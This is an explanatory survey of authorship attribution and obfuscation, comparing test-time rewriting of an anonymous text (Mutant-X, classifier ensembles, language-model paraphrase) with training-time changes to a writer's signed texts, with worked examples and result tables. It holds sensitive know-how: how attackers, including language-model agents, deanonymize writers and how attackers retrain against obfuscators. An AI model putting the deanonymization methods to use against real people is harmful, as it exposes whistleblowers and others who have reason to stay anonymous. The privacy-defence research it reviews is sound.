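# Authorship obfuscation at test time and defences at training time: what each protects against

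## How a text gives away its author, and where a defence can step in

Authorship attribution is the practice of identifying the writer of a text from its style and content. Scholars developed it to settle disputes over unsigned and pseudonymous works, and investigators later used it in criminal cases. It can also expose people with good reasons to stay anonymous. If an employee blogs under her own name and then posts an anonymous complaint about her firm, the firm can compare the complaint with a large sample of her writing. The blog posts are her signed texts, meaning public writings that carry her name or username, and the complaint is the anonymous text, whose authorship she wants to hide.

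She can change the complaint so that the firm's attribution model (the classifier or language model used to identify a text's author) misattributes it. Alternatively, she or the site that hosts her blog can change the blog posts before they go online, so that a model trained on them learns her writing style incorrectly.

The best-known case of attribution is *The Federalist*, a series of 77 newspaper essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published anonymously in 1787 and 1788. Whether Hamilton or Madison wrote twelve of them remained in dispute. *Inference in an Authorship Problem* (Mosteller and Wallace, 1963) addressed the question by counting words. Sentence length didn't distinguish the two men, since Hamilton averaged 34.55 words a sentence in his undisputed essays and Madison 34.59. But Hamilton wrote "upon" about three times in every 1,000 words, and Madison about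 once in 6,000. Mosteller and Wallace combined the rates of many such words and concluded that Madison wrote all twelve.

### The attack, step by step

An attacker starts by collecting signed texts from everyone who might have written the anonymous one. According to Wang's (2023) survey, *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks*, an attack on English text needs several thousand words from each candidate and an anonymous text of at least several hundred words. A longer public record increases the risk, up to a point. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) had a language model judge whether a particular journalist wrote a given news article. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model finds most of the journalist's articles and rarely credits the journalist with other people's, rose from 0.674 with 10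 signed articles to 0.827 with 500. Most of the gain had come by about 300 articles.

Next the attacker trains a model on the collected texts, each labelled with its author's name. Function words such as "of", "to" and "upon" are the traditional evidence. They carry grammar more than meaning, so a writer uses them at a fairly steady rate from one subject to the next. Burrows' Delta, a standard method described in *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* (2026), compares texts using only their 50 to 1,000 most frequent words. Other methods add punctuation, sentence length and the range of a writer's vocabulary. These features work better together. Zhang and Zhang's model reached an F1 of 0.827 with all its features, 0.728 with only vocabulary measures, and 0.62 with only sentence structure and punctuation.

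Many researchers now fine-tune a pretrained language model to place texts by the same person close together, instead of picking features by hand. Huang, Chen and Shu (2024) report in *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs* that such models perform better but that their attributions are harder to explain.

Topic is an unreliable clue to authorship. Mosteller and Wallace considered words like "war" dangerous evidence because their frequency depends on the subject of the essay. A modern model uses such words anyway unless its builder prevents it. Researchers call the resulting error topic confusion, and *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (2026) describes it as linking an author to a topic instead of a style.

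Topic does not seem to explain most of the accuracy, so anonymous writers probably can't hide just by changing the subject. Wang's survey describes an experiment in which eight Dutch students with similar schooling wrote on the same fixed topics, and a model still told pairs of them apart more than 80% of the time. *Consistent yet Contextual* (2026) reports a test on Reddit in which a model learned each user's writing from some communities and then had to recognise it in others. Accuracy dropped modestly.

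The last step is to match the text to an author, which Wang illustrates with a scenario based on a real lawsuit. Machine Zone, a mobile game company, sued the anonymous author of a hostile review on the job site Glassdoor and tried to make Glassdoor identify them. An appeals court sided with Glassdoor. Wang asked what would have happened if the company had analysed the prose instead, using 17 authors from a research corpus as stand-ins for the employees, with about 6,500 words from each. A withheld sample stood in for the review. A simple classifier that looked only at function words ranked the true author first, with a probability of 0.18, compared with 0.06 for a random guess. The classifier was far from certain, but the company would have known whom to look at first. Wang then used translation software to translate the "review" into German and back, which changed a few words, and the true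 author fell to third place. This was a single trial on one text, so it is only an illustration.

A large pool of candidate authors protects a writer less than one might expect. Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012), in *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*, tested attribution with up to 100,000 candidates. According to Wang, they identified the right author more than 20% of the time, compared with a 1 in 100,000 chance for a random guess.

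Language models have since automated the whole sequence. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, describe an attack in which a model extracts revealing details from someone's posts, searches a large set of profiles for similar ones, reasons about the closest matches and attaches a confidence level to its choice. Besides writing style, the details include interests, location and other things the person let slip, which changing punctuation does not remove. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, show that the newest models can often name an author from memory, with no writing samples to compare and no list of candidates.

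### Three versions of the task, and how to score them

In closed-set attribution, as in the Machine Zone scenario, the attacker has a list of candidates and knows that the true author is on it. In open-set attribution the author may be missing from the list, so a good method must be able to answer "none of these". In verification the attacker has one suspect and tries to determine whether that person wrote the text. An attacker with an incomplete list can also run verification on each candidate in turn.

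Confirming a suspected author is much easier than finding an unknown one. Zhang and Zhang's system reached an F1 of 0.827 on a verification task in which half the articles were by the journalist in question. When the same system had to find the author without being given a suspect, its first guess was right 7.8% of the time, and the true author was among its top three guesses 15.6% of the time. A defence that looks strong against an open search may therefore do little for someone whose employer already suspects them.

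Accuracy, the share of texts for which the model names the right author, means little without the number of candidates. An accuracy of 30% is worse than a coin toss between two people and three times better than chance among ten. When the attacker may decline to answer, researchers report two numbers instead. Precision is the share of the names given that are right, and recall is the share of all targets correctly named. Lermen and colleagues took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their LinkedIn profiles, stripped out the direct identifiers, and set a web-searching model to find them again. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, which is a precision of 90% and a recall of 67%. F1 combines the two:

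F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here that gives about 0.77. Recall is the chance that a hidden author is exposed, and precision determines how much an accuser can rely on the attributed name.

Evaluating a defence also requires measuring semantic similarity and fluency, because randomly scrambling a text would defeat any attribution model but make the text unreadable. To measure semantic similarity, researchers use a language model to convert the original and altered texts into vectors, then take the cosine of the angle between them, where 1 means that the vectors point the same way. To measure fluency, they often use perplexity, which is how improbable a text is, word by word, according to a language model. Ordinary prose has low perplexity.

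Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *I Am No One*, report a case where the extra measures change the verdict on a method. They trained a classifier on blog posts by ten authors and tested it on altered posts by the same people. One existing method, which paraphrases a text while adding heavy random noise, cut the classifier's F1 from 0.66 to 0.07, but it also raised perplexity from 41 to roughly 8,770 and lowered similarity to 0.59, leaving text that nobody could publish. Khan and colleagues also warn that F1 can fall because an edit has deleted content, not only because it has hidden the author's style. Similarity scores catch only some of these deletions, since a text can lose a name or a date and still score high.

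### The two roles of a text

In this attack, a model learns from signed texts and then has to name the writer of another text. Test-time obfuscation changes the text to be attributed, while a training-time defence changes the signed texts.

Describing a defence as editing "before release" blurs this line. In *UPTON*, Wang, Le and Lee (2023) present a tool that a publishing platform can use to alter its users' signed posts. They stress that it acts before the texts are published, while obfuscation happens after the attacker has trained a model. But a whistleblower who rewrites her complaint the night before she posts it is also editing before release. This is still test-time obfuscation, because the complaint is the text she wants to hide and no model has learned her style from it. The edit would serve the same purpose even if her firm trained its model months after she posted the complaint.

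Security researchers make the same division for machine learning in general. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call it evasion when someone alters the samples that a finished model receives, and poisoning when someone alters its training data. They call the person who makes the changes the attacker, but with authorship the "attack" protects the writer. They also describe clean-label poisoning, in which the training samples change but their labels stay correct. Training-time defences for signed texts have to take this form, because a platform must keep publishing a blogger's posts under the blogger's own name.

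Whether a text counts as anonymous or signed depends on the attack. Suppose someone posts on Reddit under a username. An attacker who wants the legal name behind the account treats the posts as anonymous texts. An attacker who wants to know whether the same person runs a second, secret account treats them as signed texts, with the username as the label. Lermen and colleagues tested both kinds of linking. The same edit to those posts is test-time obfuscation against the first attacker and a training-time defence against the second.

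A writer can alter her anonymous text until she posts it, even if the attacker's model has existed for years. Altering her signed texts may be impractical or come too late, because there may be thousands of them and the attacker may already have copies of the old ones in their original form.

### One word, two authors

A model with a single feature can illustrate both defences. Suppose the feature is how many times a writer uses "however" per 1,000 words, and that author A averages 2 and author B averages 8 in their signed texts. The model attributes an anonymous text to the author with the nearer average, so the dividing line is 5.

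If A uses "however" at an average rate of 2 and B at 8, the model attributes a text to whichever author's average is closer. When B writes an anonymous text in the usual way, at a rate of 8, the model names B. To escape, B can replace some of the "howevers" with "but" or "though" until the rate is 3. That is 1 away from A's average and 5 away from B's, so the model names A. Lowering the rate only to 6 would not work, because 6 is still closer to B's average.

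Alternatively, B can leave the anonymous text at 8, and the platform that publishes both authors can alter their signed texts so that B's average 2 and A's average 8. The attacker trains a model on the altered texts, and it learns to associate each author with the other's habits. B's unaltered text at 8 then matches A's average.

| | A's signed texts | B's signed texts | B's anonymous text | Model names |
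|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 2 | 8 | 8 | B |
| Test-time obfuscation | 2 | 8 | 3 | A |
| Training-time defence | 8 | 2 | 8 | A |
| Both at once | 8 | 2 | 3 | B |

Both defences create a mismatch between the training text and the anonymous text. The platform changes the training text, and the author changes the anonymous text. Each defence can succeed alone, but together they can cancel out, as in the last row. If the platform has moved B's signed texts down to 2 and B, unaware of this, moves the anonymous text down to 3, the two match again and the model attributes the anonymous text to B.

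The result in the training-time row also depends on changing A's texts. If the platform had changed only B's, both authors would average 2, an anonymous text at 8 would be equally far from each, and the attacker would have to guess at random. That would still protect B, but less well, which helps explain why a platform with access to everyone's posts is better placed to run this defence than a lone author.

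Word counts vary more in real texts than in the table. B would be expected to use "however" four times in a 500-word post, and the model would wrongly attribute the post to A if the word appeared two or fewer times. If the counts follow the Poisson distribution, a standard model for rare events that Mosteller and Wallace found to fit Hamilton's "upon" rather well, this happens about 24% of the time with no defence. Attackers reduce the error by using hundreds of features together, so moving "however" from 8 to 3 is no longer enough by itself to change the attribution. The defender has to work out which features affect the attribution most and change enough of them without spoiling the sense, so many defences use an attribution model of their own to choose the edits.

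## Word-level edits chosen with the help of an attribution model

The first tools to use an attribution model this way left the rewriting to the author. Anonymouth (2012) used an attribution program called JStylo to find the habits that gave a writer away, then suggested changes. If a text contained too many different words, for instance, it might suggest replacing short, unusual words with longer ones that already appeared elsewhere in the text. *A Girl Has No Name* (Mahmood et al., 2019) reports that eight of the ten people in a user study managed to hide their authorship with Anonymouth. But people can find such suggestions hard to carry out, so Mahmood and colleagues built Mutant-X, which makes the changes itself. Several later studies modified or attacked Mutant-X, and together they give a fairly full picture of what this approach can and can't do.

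### How Mutant-X works

Mutant-X starts from the anonymous text and a classifier that attributes it to its true author. It searches for a version with the same meaning that the classifier attributes to someone else. Mutant-X doesn't need the author's earlier writing, because the classifier was already trained on it.

The search is a genetic algorithm, which means that it makes random variations on a solution, keeps the best ones and varies those again:

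1. Mutant-X makes five copies of the text and replaces 5% of the words in each, or about 25 words in a 500-word post. It picks the words at random but leaves proper nouns alone.
2. It cuts some pairs of copies in two at a random point and joins the first half of one to the second half of the other, in case each has useful changes that the other lacks.
3. It scores every version and keeps the best five.
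4. It makes five new copies of each of those and carries on for up to 25 rounds, stopping as soon as the classifier names another author.

Because the changes are random, Mutant-X runs this search 100 times on each text and returns the successful version closest in meaning to the original.

The replacement words come from a word embedding, which represents each word as a vector so that words with similar uses lie close together. An ordinary embedding therefore puts "good" and "bad" near each other, despite their opposite meanings. To correct this, Mahmood and colleagues reordered each word's neighbours using a list of positive and negative words, after which the nearest neighbours of "good" included "solid", "respectable" and "commendable". Mutant-X chooses at random among the five nearest neighbours, ignoring any that are too far away.

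The score, or fitness, of a version x of the original text A is

F(x, A) = 1 / (α × C(x) + (1 − α) × (1 − M(x, A)))

C(x) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the true author. M(x, A) is METEOR, a similarity score from 0 to 1 designed for judging translations. METEOR matches the words of two texts, counting synonyms and other forms of the same word as matches, and lowers the score if the matched words come in a different order. Mahmood and colleagues set the weight α to 0.75 after pilot tests, so lowering the classifier's probability counts three times as much as preserving the meaning.

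### One round on a short sentence

Suppose the employee's complaint contains the sentence "The managers hid the report because they feared a big fine", and the classifier gives a probability of 0.70 that she is the author. To keep the example small, each copy changes only one word. The probabilities and similarity scores are invented.

| Version | Probability of true author | Similarity | Fitness |
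|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.90 |
| "big" becomes "large" | 0.66 | 0.97 | 1.99 |
| "hid" becomes "concealed" | 0.48 | 0.97 | 2.72 |
| "fine" becomes "penalty" | 0.56 | 0.97 | 2.34 |
| "fine" becomes "lawsuit" | 0.50 | 0.85 | 2.42 |

Replacing "hid" helps most. Replacing "big" barely helps, presumably because many of her colleagues also write "big". The version with "lawsuit" changes what she is alleging, but it still scores higher than the version with "penalty" because α puts so much weight on the classifier. If α were 0.5, "penalty" would score higher, 3.39 to 3.08.

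Mutant-X might then cross the "concealed" version with the "penalty" version by cutting both after "report" and swapping the endings. This produces the original sentence and "The managers concealed the report because they feared a big penalty". If the new sentence has a similarity of 0.94 and the classifier now gives the employee a probability of 0.31, its fitness is 4.04. If a colleague has a probability of 0.45, the classifier attributes the text to the colleague and the search ends. If the employee still has the highest probability, Mutant-X keeps the best versions and alters them again.

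### Results against the classifier that guided the search

Mahmood and colleagues tested Mutant-X against two classifiers, using blog posts and essays by paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, with 5 or 10 candidate authors in each test. One classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It used Writeprints, a standard set of style features that includes letter frequencies, function words, punctuation and parts of speech. The other was a neural network that took word embeddings as input.

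Mutant-X lowered attribution accuracy by 12 to 64 percentage points, with an average of 37, compared with an average of 14 for three earlier automatic tools. It also preserved meaning better, with an average METEOR score of 0.51 against 0.38. The largest drop was on essays by five authors, where the random forest's accuracy fell from 87% to 23%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. The smallest was on blog posts by five authors, where the neural network's accuracy fell from 97% to 85%, even though Mutant-X had consulted that same network.

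Many of the edits read naturally, such as "give" for "provide" or "infants" for "babies", but others don't. Mutant-X turned an "online reputation management toolbox" into a "wrench" and "a group of women" into "a organization of women". It also turned "If this is a fact" into "If this is a hunch", which Mahmood and colleagues call a fairly subtle change. The difference would probably matter to a whistleblower, so she would have to check every edit herself.

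### How much access a writer has to the attacker's model

The 87% to 23% result assumes that the writer can query the attacker's classifier as often as she likes. What she can do depends heavily on how much access she has.

A writer with white-box access, meaning access to the attribution model's full parameters, can calculate how strongly each feature of her text points to her and change the most revealing features first.

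If she can only submit texts and see the probabilities, she has to work by trial and error, as Mutant-X does. This is usually called black-box access, though researchers use "black-box" and "white-box" loosely. Mahmood and colleagues classify A4NT, a neural obfuscator from 2018, as black-box, while *Avengers Ensemble! Improving Transferability of Authorship Obfuscation* (Haroon, Zaffar and colleagues, 2021) classifies it as white-box.

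If she can submit texts but sees only the name the model picks, the fitness formula loses its most important term. A change that cuts her probability from 0.70 to 0.48 looks the same as a change that does nothing, since the model's output is her name both times. She can still make progress by starting with a heavily altered text that the model already gets wrong and undoing changes as long as the output is still the wrong name.

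The writer usually has no access to the attacker's classifier. Wang's survey of defences assumes that she has no control over the attacker's data, model or training. In his Machine Zone scenario, the company could have trained a classifier on its own computers from staff emails, memos and work reports. The employee could not have queried it and might never have learned that it existed. Even if the company had given her access, each query would have shown it a draft of her review. With five versions of a text, five new copies of each per round, 25 rounds and 100 runs, Mutant-X can also need about 60,000 queries for a text that is hard to disguise.

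One way around this is to use a distance measure instead of a classifier. *Heuristic Authorship Obfuscation* (2019) describes a search for the least damaging paraphrase that is far enough from the author's known writing. It uses the Jensen-Shannon distance, which measures how much two frequency distributions differ, and the writer can compute it herself from her own signed texts. The method defeated several verification programs that were state of the art at the time. Another option is to have a language model rewrite the whole text.

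Alternatively, she can train a surrogate model to stand in for the attacker's and tune her edits on that. The edits then have to transfer, meaning they must also work on the attacker's model, which she has never seen. UPTON, the tool that lets a platform alter its users' signed posts, also relies on a surrogate.

### Why the edits often fail on another model

Mahmood and colleagues tested transfer and found it poor. They used the random forest to guide changes to essays by five authors, then gave the altered essays to other classifiers.

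| Attacker's classifier | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| The random forest that guided the edits | 87% | 23% |
| Support vector machine, same features | 90% | 90% |
| Random forest, different features | 77% | 63% |
| Support vector machine, different features | 63% | 73% |
| Neural network on word embeddings | 73% | 77% |
| Same random forest method, different set of candidates | 100% | 100% |
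| Same random forest method, fewer candidates | 100% | 100% |
| Majority vote of several classifiers | 93% | 90% |

Switching from a random forest to a support vector machine, which classifies texts by drawing boundaries between authors in feature space, eliminated the whole effect, even with identical features. Changing the list of candidates, which a writer is unlikely to know, also eliminated it. The apparent gains in accuracy, such as 63% to 73%, are probably noise because the test set was small, with only a single essay for one of the five authors.

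Two classifiers trained on the same features can rely on very different ones. Haroon and colleagues found that their random forest relied most on spaces, the letter "a", the digit "1" and the words "is" and "had", while one of the boundaries of their support vector machine relied most on "by", "and", "was", "in" and "that". Mahmood and colleagues found that Mutant-X changed the rates of letter combinations and of words that occur only once, but hardly changed the rates of articles, prepositions and punctuation. The edits changed the features the random forest relied on and probably left alone most of those a support vector machine would use. They also left alone the function words that attribution has relied on since *The Federalist*.

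Mutant-X makes this worse by stopping as soon as the classifier attributes the text to someone else. The finished text is then only just past the decision boundary, so a classifier with a slightly different boundary can attribute it to the original author again. Haroon and colleagues cite work by Gröndahl and Asokan in which edits tuned on one classifier failed even against a retrained classifier of the same type.

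### Tuning the edits on ten classifiers at once

Haroon and colleagues kept Mutant-X's editing method but replaced the classifier that guides it. Their surrogate is an ensemble of ten support vector machines, each trained on only 30 Writeprints features drawn at random, that vote on who wrote the text. Each machine is weak alone, but the ensemble is fairly accurate, and an edit has to change more than one or two writing habits to swing the vote. They also removed the early stop, so Mutant-X keeps improving a text through all its rounds even after the ensemble misattributes it.

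They then altered essays with three guides (a support vector machine, a random forest and the ensemble) and ran 11 attacking classifiers on the results. The figures below are the share of altered essays that each attacker attributed to the wrong person. An asterisk marks cases where the attacker and the guide were the same type of classifier.

| Attacker's classifier | Guided by support vector machine | Guided by random forest | Guided by ensemble |
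|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 1.6% | 28.2%* | 18.4% |
| Support vector machine | 93.7%* | 26.2% | 61.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 18.5% | 19.4% | 41.6% |
| Naive Bayes | 20.6% | 18.4% | 52.9% |
| Logistic regression | 1.6% | 5.8% | 15.8% |
| Support vector machine from a separate program, JGAAP | 5.0% | 24.0% | 32.0% |
| Neural network with nine simple features | 16.9% | 25.2% | 31.0% |
| Average of all 11 | 18.3% | 21.7% | 38.0% |
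| Average without the matched classifier | 10.7% | 21.1% | 34.6% |

The published averages are 18.3%, 21.7% and 38.0%, but each includes a case where the attacker's model matches the one that guided the edits, which a writer can't count on. Without those cases, the ensemble averages 34.6% and the random forest 21.1%, so the ensemble's lead falls from about 16 points to 13.5.

That is still a real improvement, but it leaves about two texts in three attributed to the right author. It probably also overestimates the effect of the edits, because the measure counts every wrong attribution, including any that the classifier would have made on the original text. For example, the neural network with nine features misattributed 31.0% of the essays edited with the ensemble's guidance, but in Mahmood and colleagues' tests a similar network misattributed 40% of unaltered essays by five authors. The two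 studies grouped the authors differently, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but it's possible that the edits had no effect on this classifier.

The ensemble's edits also preserved less meaning, with an average METEOR score of 0.36, compared with 0.42 for the random forest and 0.40 for the support vector machine. Haroon and colleagues think this is because edits that transfer have to change the text more substantially to fool many models.

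They also expected that ensembles whose members disagreed more would transfer better, but found the opposite. Their explanation is that disagreement makes an ensemble less confident even when it is right. Mutant-X treats low confidence as a sign that the author is hidden, so it makes worse choices. If that is correct, the problem is how Mutant-X uses the score, and a different search might still benefit from more varied surrogates.

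### Spotting an altered text

So far the attacker has used an ordinary classifier and assumed that the text was unaltered. An adaptive attacker, who suspects that the author used an obfuscator, can attribute the text more accurately.

Such an attacker can check whether a text has been altered. Mahmood, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2020), in *A Girl Has A Name*, based their detectors on the observation that automatic edits leave words that are slightly odd in context. A detector first uses a language model, either BERT or GPT-2, to estimate how likely each word is given the words around it, and then sorts these values. Some versions count how many words fall into each range of likelihood, while others plot the values as a curve and pass the picture to an image-recognition network. Finally, a classifier trained on original and altered texts labels the text as one or the other. They tried every combination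 of language model, measure of likelihood, representation and classifier, which gave 160 designs.

The test mixed original essays and blog posts with others that three obfuscators had altered. The obfuscators were Mutant-X, DS-PAN (a rule-based simplifier that swaps synonyms and deletes asides), and a tool that moves a text's style towards the average. Between 85% and 90% of the texts were originals, on the assumption that most people don't use obfuscators. The detectors were trained on texts by five authors and tested on texts by five others.

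The best of 160 designs for each dataset reached an F1 between 0.77 and 0.95, with an average of 0.87. These scores are a ceiling because the best design was picked separately for each dataset. Half of the designs averaged 0.72 or less. The average error rate was 0.07 for DS-PAN and 0.72 for Mutant-X, so the detectors usually missed texts that Mutant-X had altered.

Only 59 of the 127 altered essays and 184 of the 571 altered blog posts fooled the attribution model, and these were easier to detect than altered texts in general. The best F1 for detecting them was 0.95 for essays and 0.83 for blog posts, compared with 0.92 and 0.77 for all altered texts. A likely reason is that a text has to change a lot before it is misattributed, and more changes mean more odd words.

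Detecting that a text has been altered doesn't identify its author. A firm that receives an anonymous complaint already knows that the author wants to hide, so it learns little more from finding out that she used software. Detection mainly helps an attacker choose what to do next, because a model trained on altered texts is much better at attributing them.

### Training on altered texts

The attacker already has signed texts by every candidate. If he also has a copy of the obfuscator, he can run it on those texts and train his model on the output, using the true author labels. In the "however" example, author B hid by cutting the word's rate from 8 to 3. If an obfuscator made that cut and the attacker runs it on B's signed texts, their average will also drop to about 3, and the anonymous text will match them again.

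Zhai, Rusert and colleagues tested this in *A Girl Has A Name, And It's ... Adversarial Authorship Attribution for Deobfuscation* (2022), using 100 posts from each of 15 bloggers, 80 of them for training and 20 for testing. The attacker's model was a random forest on Writeprints features, the same combination that guided Mutant-X's edits. Random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

| Attacker trained on | Accuracy on original posts | Accuracy on DS-PAN posts | Accuracy on Mutant-X posts |
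|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 76.7% | 50.7% | 44.3% |
| DS-PAN posts | 57.3% | 68.6% | 57.3% |
| Mutant-X posts | 72.0% | 48.5% | 75.7% |
| DS-PAN and Mutant-X posts | 68.3% | 63.9% | 69.0% |
| All three | 66.3% | 61.2% | 68.8% |

Against an attacker who suspects nothing, DS-PAN cuts accuracy by 26 points and Mutant-X by 32. If the attacker knows which program the author used and trains on its output, accuracy recovers to 68.6% for DS-PAN and 75.7% for Mutant-X. That leaves Mutant-X with one point of protection, although it should have an advantage here because its edits target exactly this type of classifier. An attacker who knows only that the author used one of the two programs does slightly worse, at 63.9% for DS-PAN and 69.0% for Mutant-X. Zhai and colleagues summarise the overall change as a fall in the obfuscators' effect from 20–30% to 5–10%.

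If the attacker prepares for DS-PAN but the author used Mutant-X, his accuracy is 57.3%, 13 points higher than if he had not prepared. If he prepares for Mutant-X but the author used DS-PAN, his accuracy is 48.5%, slightly below the 50.7% of an attacker who trained only on originals. That gap is about seven posts out of 300, so it may be chance, but the preparation clearly didn't help. Zhai and colleagues conclude that training on altered texts tends to help even when the attacker guesses the wrong method, though it helped in one of the two wrong guesses they tested.

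The attacker can also be wrong about whether the author altered the text at all. A model trained on the output of both obfuscators gets 68.3% on original posts, a loss of 8.4 points, which is smaller than the loss obfuscation would cause an unprepared attacker. An attacker who trains a model on original posts and the output of both obfuscators doesn't have to guess which program the author used, and that model was right between 61% and 69% of the time on each kind of text.

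Zhai and colleagues also separated two reasons why the training helps. When the author uses Mutant-X, training on DS-PAN's output improves accuracy by 13 points, and this gain must come from seeing altered text in general. Training on Mutant-X's own output adds another 18 points, so knowing the specific program matters more. This is a weakness of published tools such as Mutant-X, whose public code anyone can run on a suspect's blog. A writer would be safer with a program that the attacker doesn't have, or one whose edits are hard to predict. Haroon and colleagues chose random groups of features for their ensemble partly for that reason, although they didn't test it against an attacker who trains on its output.

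DS-PAN's texts were harder to attribute after training than Mutant-X's, apparently because DS-PAN changes more. It also damages the text more, with an average METEOR score of 0.38 compared with 0.46 for Mutant-X. Neither program consistently produced publishable prose. For example, one blogger wrote that homework was minimal but the reading load was daunting, and Mutant-X changed this to "Prep is minimum, but the read load is daunt".

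Some newer obfuscators resist retrained classifiers better. Khan and colleagues used a language model to rewrite reviews, and a classifier retrained on the rewritten reviews reached an F1 of only 0.35, compared with 0.77 on the originals.

### Tests against newer models

Most of these experiments used classifiers that are now dated. Random forests on hand-picked features were a reasonable choice in 2019, but an attacker today would more likely use a fine-tuned language model.

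In *Two Birds with One Stone*, Rao, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned XLM-R, a multilingual language model, to tell which of eight AI models had written a text, and then tested Mutant-X against it on 500 English texts. Mutant-X lowered the classifier's accuracy by 0.6 to 9.0 points depending on which model had written the text, or 3.8 on average. Translating the texts into French and back, which uses no attribution model, lowered it by 4.4 to 17.0 points, or 11.5 on average. Rao and colleagues ran the public Mutant-X code with its default settings, so it was presumably choosing its edits with its own older classifier and not XLM-R. If so, this is another case in which edits chosen against one classifier transferred poorly to another.

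Machines wrote the texts in this test, and their habits may be easier or harder to disguise than a person's. Still, the result fits what Mahmood and colleagues found with human writers in 2019. Replacing scattered words leaves the order of ideas and the sentence structure intact, and a model that reads whole passages can use both. Translation changes sentence structure as well as vocabulary.

An attribution model can also guide the edits without choosing each word. *Personalized Author Obfuscation with Large Language Models* (2025) first asked language models simply to disguise a text's author, which worked very well for some writers and poorly for others. It then used SHAP, which estimates how much each feature contributed to a model's decision, to find the habits that gave each writer away to a verification model, and told the language model to target those habits. The personalised instructions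 made the results more even across writers and better overall. Anonymouth (2012) took a similar approach but left the rewriting to the author.

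## Rewriting the anonymous text without access to the attacker's model

Edits chosen using one attribution model often fail against another. A writer can avoid this problem with a rewriter that uses no attribution model and changes as much of her style as it can. Such a rewriter is easier to use than Mutant-X and can alter sentence structure as well as vocabulary. But she cannot tell from it whether the rewrite worked, so she has to rely on experiments with other people's texts.

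### Asking a language model to write differently

The simplest method is to give a language model a short prompt asking it to rewrite the text. Wang (2025), in *Defending Against Authorship Attribution Attacks with Large Language Models*, tested five models on texts by 45 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who had each supplied at least 6,500 words of formal writing. Llama 3.1 and Ministral, with 8 billion parameters each, and Gemma 2, with 9 billion, were small enough to run on a good personal computer. The other two, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were much larger commercial models from 2024.

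Wang held back one text per person and trained three attribution models on the rest: a logistic regression (a simple statistical classifier) that used only function words, a support vector machine that used a wider range of style features, and RoBERTa, a fine-tuned language model. Each rewriter then paraphrased the 45 held-back texts five times. The prompt asked it to keep the core meaning and didn't mention authorship. The figures below are the share of texts that each attribution model matched to the right person.

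| Rewriter | Function words | Support vector machine | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original texts) | 67% | 73% | 87% |
| Gemma 2 | 3% | 8% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 | 4% | 5% | 1% |
| Ministral | 4% | 7% | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15% | 17% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 41% | 41% | 56% |

Random guessing would identify the author about 2% of the time, so the small models removed nearly all of the attackers' advantage, while the larger ones left much of it in place. Top-five accuracy also matters, because an employer can investigate several suspects. The function-word model had the true author in its top five for 87% of the original texts, 62% of GPT-4o's paraphrases and about 15% of the small models' paraphrases, compared with 11% by chance.

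Wang also gave the models the instructions that earlier researchers had given to people trying to disguise their style. Simply asking a small model to write differently brought the attribution models' accuracy close to chance while preserving the meaning, and the rewritten text didn't look conspicuous. More elaborate prompts, including those asking the model to adopt a persona or imitate another person's writing, often protected less.

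A whistleblower can also run a small model on her own computer, so no company receives a copy of her draft.

### Telling the rewriter which habits to remove

Khan and colleagues wanted more control over what the model changes. Their method has two steps:

1. A language model reads five texts by the author and describes their sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation in plain words.
2. The model receives this profile along with the anonymous text, and rewrites the text to remove those habits while keeping the content.

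For the employee with the complaint, the profile might list short sentences, a blunt tone and frequent dashes. The rewrite would use longer, milder sentences without dashes.

The method was tested on 15,070 posts by ten bloggers and 3,959 Google reviews by nine people. The attackers were language models fine-tuned on unaltered texts. When the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 rewrote the texts, the attacker's F1 score (on a scale of 0 to 100) fell from 66.45 to 26.02 on the blogs and from 76.78 to 20.76 on the reviews. The rewritten blog posts were about as fluent as the originals, with a perplexity of 42 compared with 41, and their similarity to the originals was 0.70.

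An attacker who knew the method and retrained on rewritten reviews only got back to an F1 of 35, whereas retraining against Mutant-X recovered almost all of the lost accuracy. This may be because a language model rewrites everyone in a similar style, leaving a retrained classifier few differences to learn. Some signal still survives, since an F1 of 35 is well above the roughly 11 expected from guessing among nine reviewers.

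It is less clear that the profile is what makes the method work. Khan and colleagues compared it with a prompt that asked for a neutral style without supplying a profile, and with a plain paraphrase. Besides similarity, they measured how much distinctive vocabulary each rewrite lost:

D = Σ IDF(t) × P(t) × log(P(t) / Q(t))

The sum runs over every word t. P(t) and Q(t) are the word's frequencies in the original and the rewrite, and IDF(t) is a weight that is larger for words found in fewer texts. Dropping the name of a drug therefore raises D much more than dropping a "the".

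| Prompt | Blogs: F1 | Blogs: similarity | Blogs: D | Reviews: F1 | Reviews: similarity | Reviews: D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | 26.02 | 0.702 | 48.75 | 20.76 | 0.709 | 58.33 |
| Neutral style, no profile | 24.10 | 0.694 | 49.48 | 22.64 | 0.746 | 57.16 |
| Plain paraphrase | 36.61 | 0.752 | 41.11 | 29.37 | 0.791 | 46.87 |

Khan and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that explicit guidance matters and that plain paraphrasing does the most damage to the text. The plain paraphrase was somewhat less fluent, but it stayed closest to the original meaning and kept more of the distinctive vocabulary than the other rewrites. The profile did about two points better than the neutral-style prompt on the reviews and about two points worse on the blogs. Most of the benefit seems to come from mentioning style at all, which a writer can do without collecting samples.

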